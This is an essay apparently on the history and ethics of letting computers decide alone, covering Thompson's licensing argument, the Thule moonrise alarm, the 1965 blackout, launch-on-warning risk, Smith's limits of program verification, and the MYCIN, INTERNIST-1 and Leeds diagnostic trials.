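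Johnson and Verdicchio also deny that values have a fixed content. They write that respect for persons had no particular connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to understand it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. This weakens Moor's claim that basic values stay fairly constant. A value may keep its name for decades while people change their minds about what it requires, and a program built on the old understanding would keep applying it.

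Moor's prohibition is too broad as he stated it. He included priorities among basic values, and almost any medical decision involves such a priority, for example between a longer life and a less painful one. The prohibition would therefore bar computers from almost all medical decisions.

Despite Johnson's objection, a program that applies a priority somebody has chosen still differs from one that sets its own. A hospital committee can decide that missing an infection is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, write down the threshold of 0.1, and change it after seeing what happens to patients. Every decision the program then makes involves a value judgement made by the committee.

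The distinction becomes harder to apply when a program learns. Samuel's checkers program changed its own weights, which was harmless because the rules of checkers fixed what counted as winning. DARPA wanted its battle management system to revise its own rules after each phase of battle. Someone would first have had to define a good result, including how many sailors' lives an enemy ship was worth, or the system would have acted on a figure that no officer had chosen.

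The part of Moor's line that remains is that someone with the authority to do so should choose the priorities a program applies, find out what they lead to in practice, and be able to change them. This lets computers settle many small conflicts between values, which Moor's wording did not allow. It also requires more of the people in charge than he seems to have expected, because the advertising case shows that they cannot discover a program's effective priorities just by reading its code.

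The same difficulty also affects the tests of competence. Two hospitals could try a program on the same thousand patients, agree on every outcome, and still disagree about whether the program was competent to act alone, because one cared mainly about missed infections and the other about needless prescriptions.

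## The view that narrow systems cannot be certified to act alone

James Moor expected evidence to show which decisions a computer could make well, but Henry Thompson thought nobody could ever gather the right evidence for the systems of the 1980s. Thompson began his IJCAI-85 paper by assuming that people could in principle build a machine with any human ability. He objected that researchers were preparing to hand serious decisions to machines without asking how anyone would license those machines.

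Doctors, pilots and teachers go through recognised training and assessment before they work unsupervised. Thompson wanted an equivalent for machines, and he argued that no special-purpose system, meaning one built for a single narrow task, could satisfy it if the task was complex. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should let a person or a machine make unsupervised decisions that seriously affect others until a recognised process has established its competence.
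2. For some tasks a realistic trial is impossible, because a failure would cost too much or because nobody can create the necessary situation.
3. Simulated trials cannot fill the gap. Their builders describe each situation using the same features that they put into the program's specification, so a feature missing from the specification will be missing from the simulation too.
4. In a complex task, a feature that normally makes no difference will sometimes determine the right action.
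5. People can notice such a feature and take it into account. A special-purpose system cannot, because it responds only to the features in its specification.
6. No test can therefore establish that a special-purpose system is competent to do a complex task alone, and nobody should empower one to do so.
7. A machine with general intelligence might notice the unexpected feature, but no reliable test would show that it had this ability.

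Thompson called the result a paradox. The machines people could build were unfit to act alone, and if somebody eventually built a fit one, nobody would know how to recognise it. He concluded that people would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future, but warned that this was harder than it sounded.

### Bills and thermostats

The argument depends on the difference between a program that breaks its specification and a specification that leaves something out. Thompson wrote a longer and angrier version of it, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, with an Edinburgh group called Computing and Social Responsibility, probably in 1984. It gives the example of a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the total used, then bills for the rest. The program may follow this rule perfectly, on a faultless computer, and still send a bill for £0.00 to someone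 who has used nothing since the last one. A mathematical proof that the program followed its rule would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was in the rule.

When a billing program makes a mistake, the company can apologise and add a condition to the rule. Thompson thought that billing programs became usable after some trial and error because they dealt with simple, definite facts such as account balances. A missile warning system has to interpret ambiguous sensor signals, whose meaning often depends on circumstances the sensors do not measure.

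Thompson gave the thermostat as an example of a machine that people were right to empower. A failure does little harm, and anyone can check that the device switches the furnace on and off at the set temperature. Temperature is also almost always the only thing that matters to the decision. With more complicated machines, he wrote, people begin to ask "But what if...", and each such question points to a feature the specification may have omitted.

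The same question applies to a thermostat. It does not detect gas, so it may cause an explosion by switching on the furnace during a leak. Thompson required a convincing demonstration that a system's specification included every feature "of conceivable relevance", and the thermostat does not meet that requirement. People accept it because leaks are rare and other precautions deal with them. Even in Thompson's easiest case, then, trusting the machine depends on judging that the omitted features will seldom matter enough to rule out its use.

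### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland, built to warn of Soviet missiles, gave a false alarm when its signals bounced off the rising moon. Engineers had designed it to detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, and nobody had considered an echo from an object some 240,000 miles away. Thompson used the incident to show that a system could meet its specification and still be wrong.

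The official account of the incident is much calmer than the popular ones and probably closer to what happened. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, reported that the warning system misidentified the echoes as a potential threat but predicted no points of impact, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. They wrote this secret study for the Pentagon in 1975, so they had access to official records and little reason to reassure the public. Borning, by contrast, wrote that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and Wright (2015) gave the same figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*.

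The incident still supports Thompson's point about specifications, and it includes a good example of a normally irrelevant feature. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made a Soviet attack on the United States very unlikely. An officer who remembered this had a reason to doubt the radar, but no engineer would have included Khrushchev's travel plans in a radar's specification.

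However, the radar had been operating for only five days, and engineers soon improved its filtering of such echoes. Borning remarked that routine use would quickly expose a problem like the moon echoes. He was more worried about faults that would appear only during an international crisis, since nobody could safely create a series of crises to test the system. This is a better argument against automatic launch than the moon incident. Thompson's title likewise predicts that fixing one oversight will leave others. Brian Smith, who argued that programs act on models that always leave something out, ended a 1985 talk on accidental nuclear war with nearly the same words, according to the Humanist Discussion Group's *The infallible computer*.

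### The power failure of 1965

Thompson's other example was the blackout that began at 5:16 p.m. on 9 November 1965. The Federal Power Commission (1965) traced it to a relay, an automatic switching device, at a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Five lines carried power north from the plant towards Toronto. In 1963 engineers had set a backup relay on each line to disconnect it if the flow reached about 375 megawatts. The lines could carry considerably more, but the relays needed a low setting to respond to faults far down the line.

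The load in 1963 was well below 375 megawatts. By November 1965 the average flow on one line had risen to 356 megawatts, partly because a plant in Ontario was having trouble and the province was importing more power. The system's operators did not know the relay's setting. That evening an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to that setting, and the relay disconnected the line. The power shifted to the other four lines and exceeded their relays' settings too, so all five were out of service within about three seconds. Some 1,500 megawatts that had been supplying the Toronto area then surged south into New York State. Within four seconds of the first disconnection the network had broken into separate pieces. The blackout affected about 30 million people.

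The relay did what its engineers had set it to do. They had expected such a high flow to mean a fault, but by 1965 it could also mean that people in Ontario needed more electricity. At Niagara nobody had anticipated losing all five lines at once. At another plant, on the St Lawrence River, the designers had planned for the loss of the lines to Canada, so five of its sixteen generators shut down automatically and the rest kept supplying nearby factories.

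The blackout is weaker evidence for human supervision. New York City did not lose power until 5:28, and the operator on duty at its electricity company had full authority to cut off some districts or disconnect the city from its neighbours. The Commission thought promptly cutting off some districts would probably have kept the power on in the rest of the city. The operator eventually tried to disconnect from the network to the north but failed. The general guidance he had been given stressed keeping the networks connected so that they could support one another. He had the general intelligence that Thompson considered necessary, but he lacked clear instructions and enough time to work out what was happening.

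### Which systems the argument covers

Thompson's 1985 conclusion was broader than his argument supported. He claimed that realistic trials were impossible for "an important subset" of special-purpose systems, but he opposed letting any of them act alone. A real-world trial can reveal features missing from a specification, because those features are present whether or not the builders thought of them. XCON's builders learned this way that some customers did not want their incomplete orders filled out.

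In the *Moonrise* article, Thompson had stated the conditions more carefully. He called it foolhardy to rely on an expert system when the situation was too complex and context-dependent for anyone to describe exhaustively, and when nobody could correct the resulting mistakes through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification. XCON met only the first condition. Automatic launch on warning met both, since after a mistaken launch there might be nobody left to correct the program. Requiring both conditions makes the argument much stronger, but means it no longer covers every complex task.

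Engineers can sometimes change the first condition too. The *Moonrise* article listed automatic trains among the proposals that worried Thompson. The French city of Lille had opened a driverless metro line in 1983. Its builders put doors along the platform edges and kept cars and pedestrians off the track, so they did not have to write a program that could cope with everything on a city street. This would not have worked for the buses that Thompson imagined machines driving, or for a missile warning system, whose designers cannot control what appears in the sky.

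### A footnote on risk

Thompson wrote that no special-purpose system should "ever be empowered to act autonomously", but in a footnote to the same paper he accepted an automated power grid. He thought it was probably worth the risk, because it usually worked and a failure would cause great inconvenience but few deaths. He considered the risk of launch on warning intolerable. By risk he meant "the integral of probability times cost", which is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all possible failures.

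After the 1965 blackout, President Lyndon Johnson hoped that engineers would make widespread blackouts "not only improbable but impossible" (The American Presidency Project). A later blackout gives a rough measure of the harm a grid failure can do. In August 2003, an alarm failed in an Ohio control room, several power lines sagged into trees, and 50 million people lost power. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) reports a cost of $6 billion and at least 11 deaths. New York officials had counted six deaths in the city, according to ABC7 New York, but Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 more deaths there than expected, most of them from disease.

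Suppose that a blackout on this scale happens once in 20 years and kills 200 people, to allow for deaths outside New York. The expected loss is

0.05 × 200 = 10 deaths a year.

The expected financial cost is 0.05 × $6 billion = $300 million a year, or $6 for each of the 50 million people affected. Most people would accept this for reliable electricity. They could hardly do without automatic relays anyway, because a person cannot respond to a fault in a fraction of a second.

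Now suppose that an accidental nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and that an automatic launch system has one chance in 1,000 of starting one in any year. The expected loss is

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 deaths a year.

This would fall to the grid's ten deaths only if the chance of an accidental launch were no more than one in ten million a year. A system that received four serious false alarms a year would then have to reject all but one in 40 million of them.

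The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disclosed a false alert on 28 May 1980. With the three already known from November 1979 and June 1980, that makes four in seven months. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned President Jimmy Carter that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert. He relied on "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible, and an automatic launch system would have removed them.

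Thompson said that launch on warning had a high probability of failure because nobody could test it effectively. This does not follow, because the probability of failure of a system that nobody can test is unknown and may be low. A better argument starts from the size of the possible loss. When a failure could kill 100 million people, the builders have to show that its probability is minute, and they cannot do this without the tests that Thompson thought impossible.

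His calculation also left out what launch on warning was supposed to achieve. Suppose the chance of a deliberate Soviet attack was one in 1,000 a year, and automatic launch would have halved it by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not destroy the American missiles in their silos. The system would then have prevented 50,000 expected deaths a year, and would have been worth having if it caused an accidental war less often than once in 2,000 years. Someone who believed these figures could accept Thompson's account of risk and still reject his conclusion.

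Nobody had good evidence for such figures either, and the benefit was probably much smaller. The United States also had missiles on submarines, which could retaliate after an attack without relying on a warning. Thompson's judgement about launch on warning therefore looks right, but he could reach it only by comparing risks. His footnote replaces an absolute ban with a rule that the more harm an unforeseen case could do, the stronger the evidence people should require before they let a machine act alone. Some special-purpose systems would qualify under this rule, and people would disagree about which. Thompson accepted this when he wrote that the tolerable level of risk was a moral and political decision.

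### The automated judge

Thompson ended his argument by considering a machine that might really have general intelligence. He took the most extreme case he could think of, a machine that dispensed criminal justice without supervision. People would want it to know the law and recognise unusual circumstances, but he thought they would also want it to recognise the responsibility of being a judge. They count on a judge to temper justice with mercy and to be influenced by what he or she has in common with the defendant. Thompson believed that bearing responsibility for a decision also affects the decision, though he admitted he could not say exactly how.

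Weizenbaum held a similar view of judges, but he thought a computer's grounds for a sentence would always be alien to humans. Thompson allowed that a machine might one day qualify, so he had to explain how anyone could tell that it did. He did not trust the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He wrote that it might be adequate for academic purposes, but "would you bet your life on it?"

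He proposed instead that the machine must "pass as human in the course of ordinary life". It would have to take part successfully in the human form of life, or "convincingly da-sein", as he put it, using the philosopher Martin Heidegger's word for the human way of existing. Years of working with other people, keeping promises and coping with misfortune would provide more varied evidence than an afternoon of typed conversation.

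Passing as human is a poor test for judges. Cruel and dishonest people also pass as human, so passing would not show that a machine was merciful. A machine with excellent judgement might also fail for reasons unrelated to justice, such as never needing to eat. The proposal is more reasonable if Thompson meant that the machine should share in human life without having to disguise what it was, but he did not make this distinction.

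Thompson also argued that if a sense of moral responsibility influences human decisions, people who study the mind should investigate where it comes from. He thought it came from human spirituality but offered no argument for this in the paper, and a reader can agree that moral responsibility affects decisions without agreeing that its origin is spiritual. He considered it a grave mistake for artificial intelligence and cognitive science to ignore questions such as how one ought to live.

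### Whether people meet the same standard

Thompson noticed that the authorities that license people do not test for general intelligence either. Medical schools and airlines assume that a candidate will respond sensibly to the unexpected. Airlines do test pilots on emergencies in flight simulators, but a simulator can present only the emergencies that somebody thought of, and Thompson had made the same objection to simulated trials of machines. If lacking a reliable test disqualifies a machine, it should apparently disqualify a pilot too.

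The best defence of treating pilots and expert systems differently is that examiners already know a lot about people. Almost any adult who saw a child on the runway would understand that it mattered, even if no instructor had mentioned children. Examiners can therefore concentrate on skills that vary between candidates, such as landing in a crosswind. Nobody knew expert systems as well, and the available evidence, such as MYCIN's advice on cholera, suggested that the programs lacked this kind of understanding.

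This defence justifies caution about machines, but it also changes Thompson's standard from a test of each candidate to long experience with a whole kind of candidate. Such experience with machines could accumulate in time. Hospitals gradually let new doctors act alone after years of supervised practice, and Digital gave XCON more freedom in much the same way. Copies of a program are also more alike than people are, so a good record for one copy is evidence about the others. Thompson could still reply that the record covers only situations that have already occurred. The same is true of the human record, though it is far longer and more varied.

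### Regulating software

Bundy and Clutterbuck, also in Edinburgh, proposed something less drastic than a ban. Their paper at the same conference, *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, called for an association of companies that would expel members for misleading customers. Under its code, a company would have to describe what a product could and could not do, its known bugs and the consequences of its failure. Bundy and Clutterbuck thought it impossible to write precise standards for every situation in advance, but often possible to recognise unreasonable conduct afterwards. A panel would judge complaints one by one and build up precedents.

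They cited Thompson's work on launch on warning and suggested that people might complain about a company that claimed to have built a reliable launch-on-warning system. Their method suited ordinary products, whose faults a panel could learn from. But the panel would not inspect products before they went on sale, because the cost would probably have been prohibitive. Membership of the association therefore did not certify a machine to act alone.

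Thompson returned to licensing fifteen years later in *Computational Systems, Responsibility and Moral Sensibility* (2000), retelling the parable of the Good Samaritan with computers in it. The innkeeper looking after the injured traveller sends for a barefoot doctor, a health worker with basic training, who consults a medical expert system by satellite. She follows its advice, perhaps without understanding the tests or the treatment. Thompson pointed out that the law typically required manufacturers to test machines to explicit standards, while software was subject to very little regulation. He wanted official regulators to take responsibility for it.

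The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Thompson as wanting to prepare computers for responsibility much as people are prepared, through training, certification and assessment. His essay's proposal is more modest. He thought training was inappropriate for machines and asked for serious steps toward regulating software.

This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that no test could establish a complex system's competence. The two are compatible if a regulator's certificate means only that a system meets minimum standards and may advise people. But that limit might not hold in practice. If the barefoot doctor cannot judge the advice and always follows it, the expert system in effect makes the decisions, even though nobody has formally authorized it to.

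### Compassion and community

In the retold parable, the robbers come before a mechanical magistrate. Thompson now explained more fully what such a magistrate would lack. He found Asimov's three laws of robotics far from sufficient for telling right from wrong. For example, cheating at cards is wrong, but this does not clearly follow from a law against injuring people. The robots' construction also prevented them from harming anyone, but they did not know that they should not do so.

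A mechanical magistrate might appeal to people because it would be dispassionate. Thompson replied that people needed compassion in a judge, which he understood as the recognition of a shared humanity, and that moral sense was impossible without it. He drew on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* to suggest that people learn what is good by taking part in the practices of their families, workplaces and other groups. A machine might therefore have to belong to such communities before it could acquire a moral sense.

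Thompson saw a "pretty nearly fatal circularity" in this. People would want evidence that a machine was capable of morality before they admitted it to their communities, but it could develop that capacity only after being admitted. People have very personal evidence that children can develop a moral sense, because they did so themselves as children. They have no such evidence for a machine. Thompson mentioned Cog, a humanlike robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose builders hoped that a plausible body would help people accept it, but he thought they had a long way to go.

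Thompson somewhat overstated the circularity, because people admit newcomers to some parts of life without first deciding that they are capable of morality. A guide dog, for example, learns to disobey an order to step into traffic, and its owner trusts it to do so because trainers have watched it in many streets. A machine could earn a limited role in the same way, and perhaps a larger one later. But a good record as a guide would not qualify a dog to judge people, and on Thompson's view a machine would need to share much more of human life before people should accept its judgement of them.

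## Whether a system's competence could be shown

In 1985 there were two kinds of evidence that a program could safely act alone. One was its record in trials, which Moor trusted. The other was a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires. Computer scientists had been developing this method, called program verification, since the 1960s, and the Pentagon had spent many millions of dollars on it. General Electric hoped to use it on washing machines, where one serious bug could wipe out the profit.

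### What a proof covers

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving a program correct could not show that it would do the right thing in the world. Smith, a critic of DARPA's plan, wrote the paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, held in Budapest that summer. He argued that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved an automatic launch-on-warning system correct.

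His argument starts with how a designer models the problem before writing any code. Someone building a program to administer a drug, for example, must decide how to describe the patient, the drug and the rate at which the body absorbs it. The designer might treat absorption as proportional to body weight or skin area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. The model leaves out irrelevant details, such as the patient's taste in music, but it may also leave out something that matters.

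Suppose the designer models patients by weight and sets the dose at 2 milligrams per kilogram. A proof can establish that the program will give every 70-kilogram patient exactly 140 milligrams, but not that this dose is safe for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, because kidneys are not in the model. The numbers and the kidneys are not Smith's, but they illustrate the gap he described. The proof compares the program with a specification, and the designer has written both in terms of the same model. Smith thought computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. They had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but none of how models relate to the world.

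Even a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the program does what its author wanted. Smith imagined a program that must take a number C and find two numbers, A and B, that multiply to give C. Its author proves that it meets this specification, tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The author had wanted 2 and 7 but had forgotten to exclude 1. If the specification is revised to exclude 1, the next version might produce -1 and -14. Smith accepted that attempting a proof was useful, because people have to state their assumptions and often find mistakes along the way.

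Smith brought the argument to the IJCAI-85 panel on expert systems that August. It applies directly to such systems because of the blindness that Winograd described. A simulation cannot close the gap, because it is also built from a model. Thompson made the same objection. Smith thought that people accept programs mostly because the programs have worked reasonably well for a long time where they are meant to be used. A proof could add to that experience but not replace it.

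Smith thought people had the same problem, because they also reason with partial models. He wrote that if it was alarming for a computer to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, it was also alarming for a person to do so, and that treaty negotiators might look for ways to slow the weapons down. But nobody expects people to be provably correct. A soldier's orders are incomplete, and people rely on his judgement when the orders no longer fit the situation. A court martial may punish him for following them blindly into an atrocity. Smith saw no prospect of building comparable judgement into a machine.

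### Why engineers trust bridges

An obvious reply is that all engineering depends on models. A bridge designer calculates with idealised beams and loads, and no theorem guarantees that the river bank will behave as calculated. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate gale four months after it opened, because its designers had treated the wind as a steady sideways push. People still drive over bridges, so it would be odd to demand more of a program.

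The comparison holds where engineers can use bridge builders' methods. Bridge builders add a margin of safety. A bridge that can carry several times its expected load will survive many errors in the model used to design it. They also learn from earlier bridges. After the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed, they tested later designs in wind tunnels. A program that sets drug doses can have a margin too. If too little of the drug is much less dangerous than too much, the designer can have the program start with a low dose and raise it only after the patient's response is measured.

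It is much harder to give a missile warning system a safety margin. A system that is slower to report an attack is more likely to miss a real one, and a quicker system is more likely to raise a false alarm. Parnas's point about abrupt changes in a program's behaviour also counts against the comparison, as does the lack of earlier nuclear wars to learn from.

Smith accepted that some subjects were easier to model than others. Following Winograd, he called a subject "systematic" if its objects and relationships were regular and people could define them in advance. His examples included warehouse stock, the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, and bacterial infections of the blood, MYCIN's original subject.

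Later specialists in software safety largely agreed with Smith about the source of the danger. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) revisited Smith's examples, drawing on a decade of recorded computer failures. Many of the failures came from carelessness, but some were so subtle that only experience had revealed them.

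### MYCIN and the specialists

Medical programs had better empirical evidence behind them than most expert systems, largely because doctors demanded it. Stanford researchers tested MYCIN three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book, describes the first two tests and is unusually frank about their faults.

Moor's figure of 75 percent evidently came from the first test of MYCIN. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, where MYCIN had been built, read the program's questions and advice for 15 patients and approved of just under 75 percent of what they saw. They knew that they were judging a computer, and they complained that a typescript gave them no feel for the patient. The second test used ten specialists, five of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts. They again approved of about 75 percent, although the team had improved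 the program considerably. Some of them took more than a year to return their forms.

The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the system's advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any clinical use. But nobody knew what score a good doctor would get. One judge had also written that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", which might have been a fair criticism or a prejudice against computers.

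The third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

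| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Treatable infections left uncovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated of five faculty specialists | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Trainee specialist | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
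| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came top, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test ruled out that all ten prescribers were equally good, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the next on the list. The safest reading is that MYCIN's advice on these cases was about as good as that of Stanford's specialists, three of whom were qualified to be judges themselves. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly, whereas the doctors who had treated the patients covered every infection partly by giving several drugs at once, often when one or none would have been enough.

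The judges often disagreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that two judges chosen at random gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 percent of the time. Because the judges accepted slightly more than half of all prescriptions, verdicts assigned at random in the same proportion would have matched about 50 percent of the time. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the judges agreed on a verdict.

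This disagreement among the judges limits what the scores can show. For one patient, four judges accepted penicillin alone and four wanted a second drug as well. The case counted against MYCIN, although penicillin alone would have worked against the organism. The team counted MYCIN as right when the experts agreed with it, even if all of them were mistaken. It did not use patients' recovery as the standard because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

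By the standards of the time, this was strong evidence for a program that gives advice, but it left out most of what could go wrong with a program acting alone. A physician had already established that every patient had infectious meningitis, and someone had written a clear summary of the facts. Nobody tested whether MYCIN would detect that a patient had a different illness, and its response to cholera suggests that it would not. No patient received treatment on its advice. In the team's own nine-step plan for developing an expert system, this kind of test was the fourth step and an extended trial in a working hospital was the sixth.

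MYCIN did not get that far, but not because of the test. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, from the same book, MYCIN's builders thought most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and would have little motive to consult it. They turned to cancer treatment and built ONCOCIN.

### INTERNIST-1 and the hard cases

INTERNIST-1 had a broader task, which was to diagnose diseases across internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers tested it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 (*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). In each case, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital had made their diagnosis, an invited expert had discussed the findings in front of colleagues, and a pathologist had then given the answer.

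The 19 patients had 43 major diseases in total. INTERNIST-1 identified 25, the hospital's doctors 28 and the expert discussants 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, compared with 13 for each group of doctors. Overall, it did nearly as well as the hospital's doctors but clearly worse than the discussants.

The way the researchers chose the cases matters at least as much as the scores. They went through 42 cases in order and rejected 23 because each involved at least one major disease missing from the program's knowledge. This was a fair way to test how well the program reasoned, since it could not name a disease it had no record of. But a program working alone in that hospital would have faced all 42 patients and could not have given a complete diagnosis for more than half of them.

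The program's most frequent fault was attributing a symptom to the wrong cause. In one case it decided that liver disease had caused a patient's low potassium, although low potassium can help bring on that condition and needed its own explanation. The program never reconsidered a finding it had already explained. Miller and colleagues could see such faults because they knew the answers, but a busy doctor might have missed them.

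Later programs had similar limits. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, published in 1994, tested four products, including a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that a panel of experts considered reasonable, but each also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. The study recommended the programs for doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions, which a program acting alone would have had to do itself.

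### Abdominal pain in British hospitals

The largest trials of the period tested a program that used statistics from past patients instead of rules from specialists. A group at Leeds in northern England wrote it for patients with sudden abdominal pain. Such pain is common and hard to diagnose, since it may be appendicitis, which needs an urgent operation, or something that will pass by itself. The program took a doctor's findings and calculated the probability of each condition on a short list. It used Bayes's theorem, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, with figures for how often each symptom had occurred in past patients with each condition.

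In 1971 the Leeds group compared the program with the hospital's surgeons on 304 patients, without letting the surgeons see its results. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent of cases, and the program in 91.8 percent. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. But the program relied on doctors to feel each patient's abdomen and record the findings, and in two cases the doctors could not agree on what to enter.

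People also decided which patients were suitable. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients who came to the same hospital with apparent acute abdominal pain. They excluded 341, more than a fifth, because the pain had lasted over a week, came with some other identifiable condition or had already gone. A program working on its own would have had to identify those patients itself.

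A much bigger trial followed in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared a period before the computers arrived with a period afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis 45.6 percent of the time before and 65.3 percent afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent of patients, but so few people died that this could easily have been chance.

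In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided the doctors into groups. Those who only filled in a structured form improved from 45.7 to 56.7 percent, while those who had the form and a computer reached 64.8 percent. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have come from using the form to ask every patient the same questions, rather than from the computer. The comparison over time also had no separate control group, so other changes in the hospitals may have helped.

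Across the hospitals, the diagnosis the computer ranked most probable was right in 68.2 percent of the cases entered. That was slightly better than the first doctor's diagnosis, but the surgical team was right in 74.2 percent after investigation and consultation. If the computer's first answer had been final, patients would probably have done worse than they did with both a computer and a team. Adams and colleagues called such systems "no substitute for consultant opinion".

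A program's accuracy also depends partly on the people who collect the findings it uses. Accuracy fell from 91.8 percent in the 1971 trial to 68.2 percent in the larger one. The later figure left out cases that doctors found too obvious to enter, and including them raised it to just over 70 percent. Most of the remaining difference probably arose because the doctors who collected the findings in the larger trial were more junior.

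### Dreyfus and the results

Stuart Dreyfus claimed that systems built from experts' rules could become competent but would never match experts. The best evidence against this claim is the blinded MYCIN test, in which a program that had only rules did as well as specialists at a leading medical school.

He had two good answers available. First, the test took place on paper. If experts owe their skill to recognising how a patient looks, a written summary removes their advantage, and the judges in the earlier tests had complained of this. Second, when the researchers later reanalysed the same data, they treated the eight judges' own prescriptions as entries and had the other judges mark them. Half of the judges scored higher than any of the ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. INTERNIST-1's result is consistent with this, since the invited discussants easily outperformed it.

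But "never" was too strong. MYCIN had matched people whom any hospital would call experts, at least on the part of the job that can be written down. The Leeds program falls outside his claim because it used statistics rather than an expert's rules, but it also lacked intuition and still outperformed experienced surgeons who had seen the patients in person. Its success gave little support to rule-based systems, since it suggests that counting past cases sometimes worked better than interviewing specialists.

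### How many trials would be enough

All these tests compared programs with doctors, and both were wrong fairly often, so a few hundred patients were enough to show a difference. Someone proposing to remove the doctor would also want to know about rare, serious mistakes, and a sample that size is far too small to measure those.

In *Expert Systems Without Computers Or Theory and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (1984), Jon Doyle of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote that people who trusted an expert system because its rules sounded reasonable and it had handled a few dozen cases were "derelict in responsibility and prudence". Nobody had a clear theory of how these programs reasoned, so nobody could predict from one success how a program would do on a slightly different case. He thought people might feel safe after thousands or hundreds of thousands of successes.

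Simple statistics supports his estimate. Suppose that a program fails in a fraction p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 - p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this probability at 5 percent:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = -3.0, approximately. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so

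p = 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

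MYCIN covered the treatable infection in all ten of its meningitis cases. The exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few trials, gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the rate of missed infections. A program that missed one such infection in four could therefore still have covered all ten.

Running 30,000 trials is feasible when the event is common. The eight British hospitals saw 12,662 patients with abdominal pain in about two years of using the computer, so they would have reached 30,000 in less than five years. XCON had handled some 80,000 orders by 1986.

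A missile warning system could not realistically be tested on 30,000 serious alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted four alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough to reach the second stage of review. At that rate, 30,000 would take 11,250 years. None of the four was a real attack, so even 30,000 alarms like them would not show whether the system would recognise one.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that the trials resemble later cases and that the program stays the same. *The Problem of Evaluation* warned that a new rule could interact with old ones and make the program do worse on cases it used to handle well. It advised builders to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after every change. This protects past successes, but strictly speaking the count of new trials starts again after each change, and XCON's developers changed its rules constantly.

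A defender of autonomous systems could fairly object that nobody certifies aircraft this way. Aviation authorities want a flight system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by trial would take a single aircraft three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers rely instead on what they know about the design. If three separate parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, and all three must fail in the same hour to cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster in any given hour is one in a billion.

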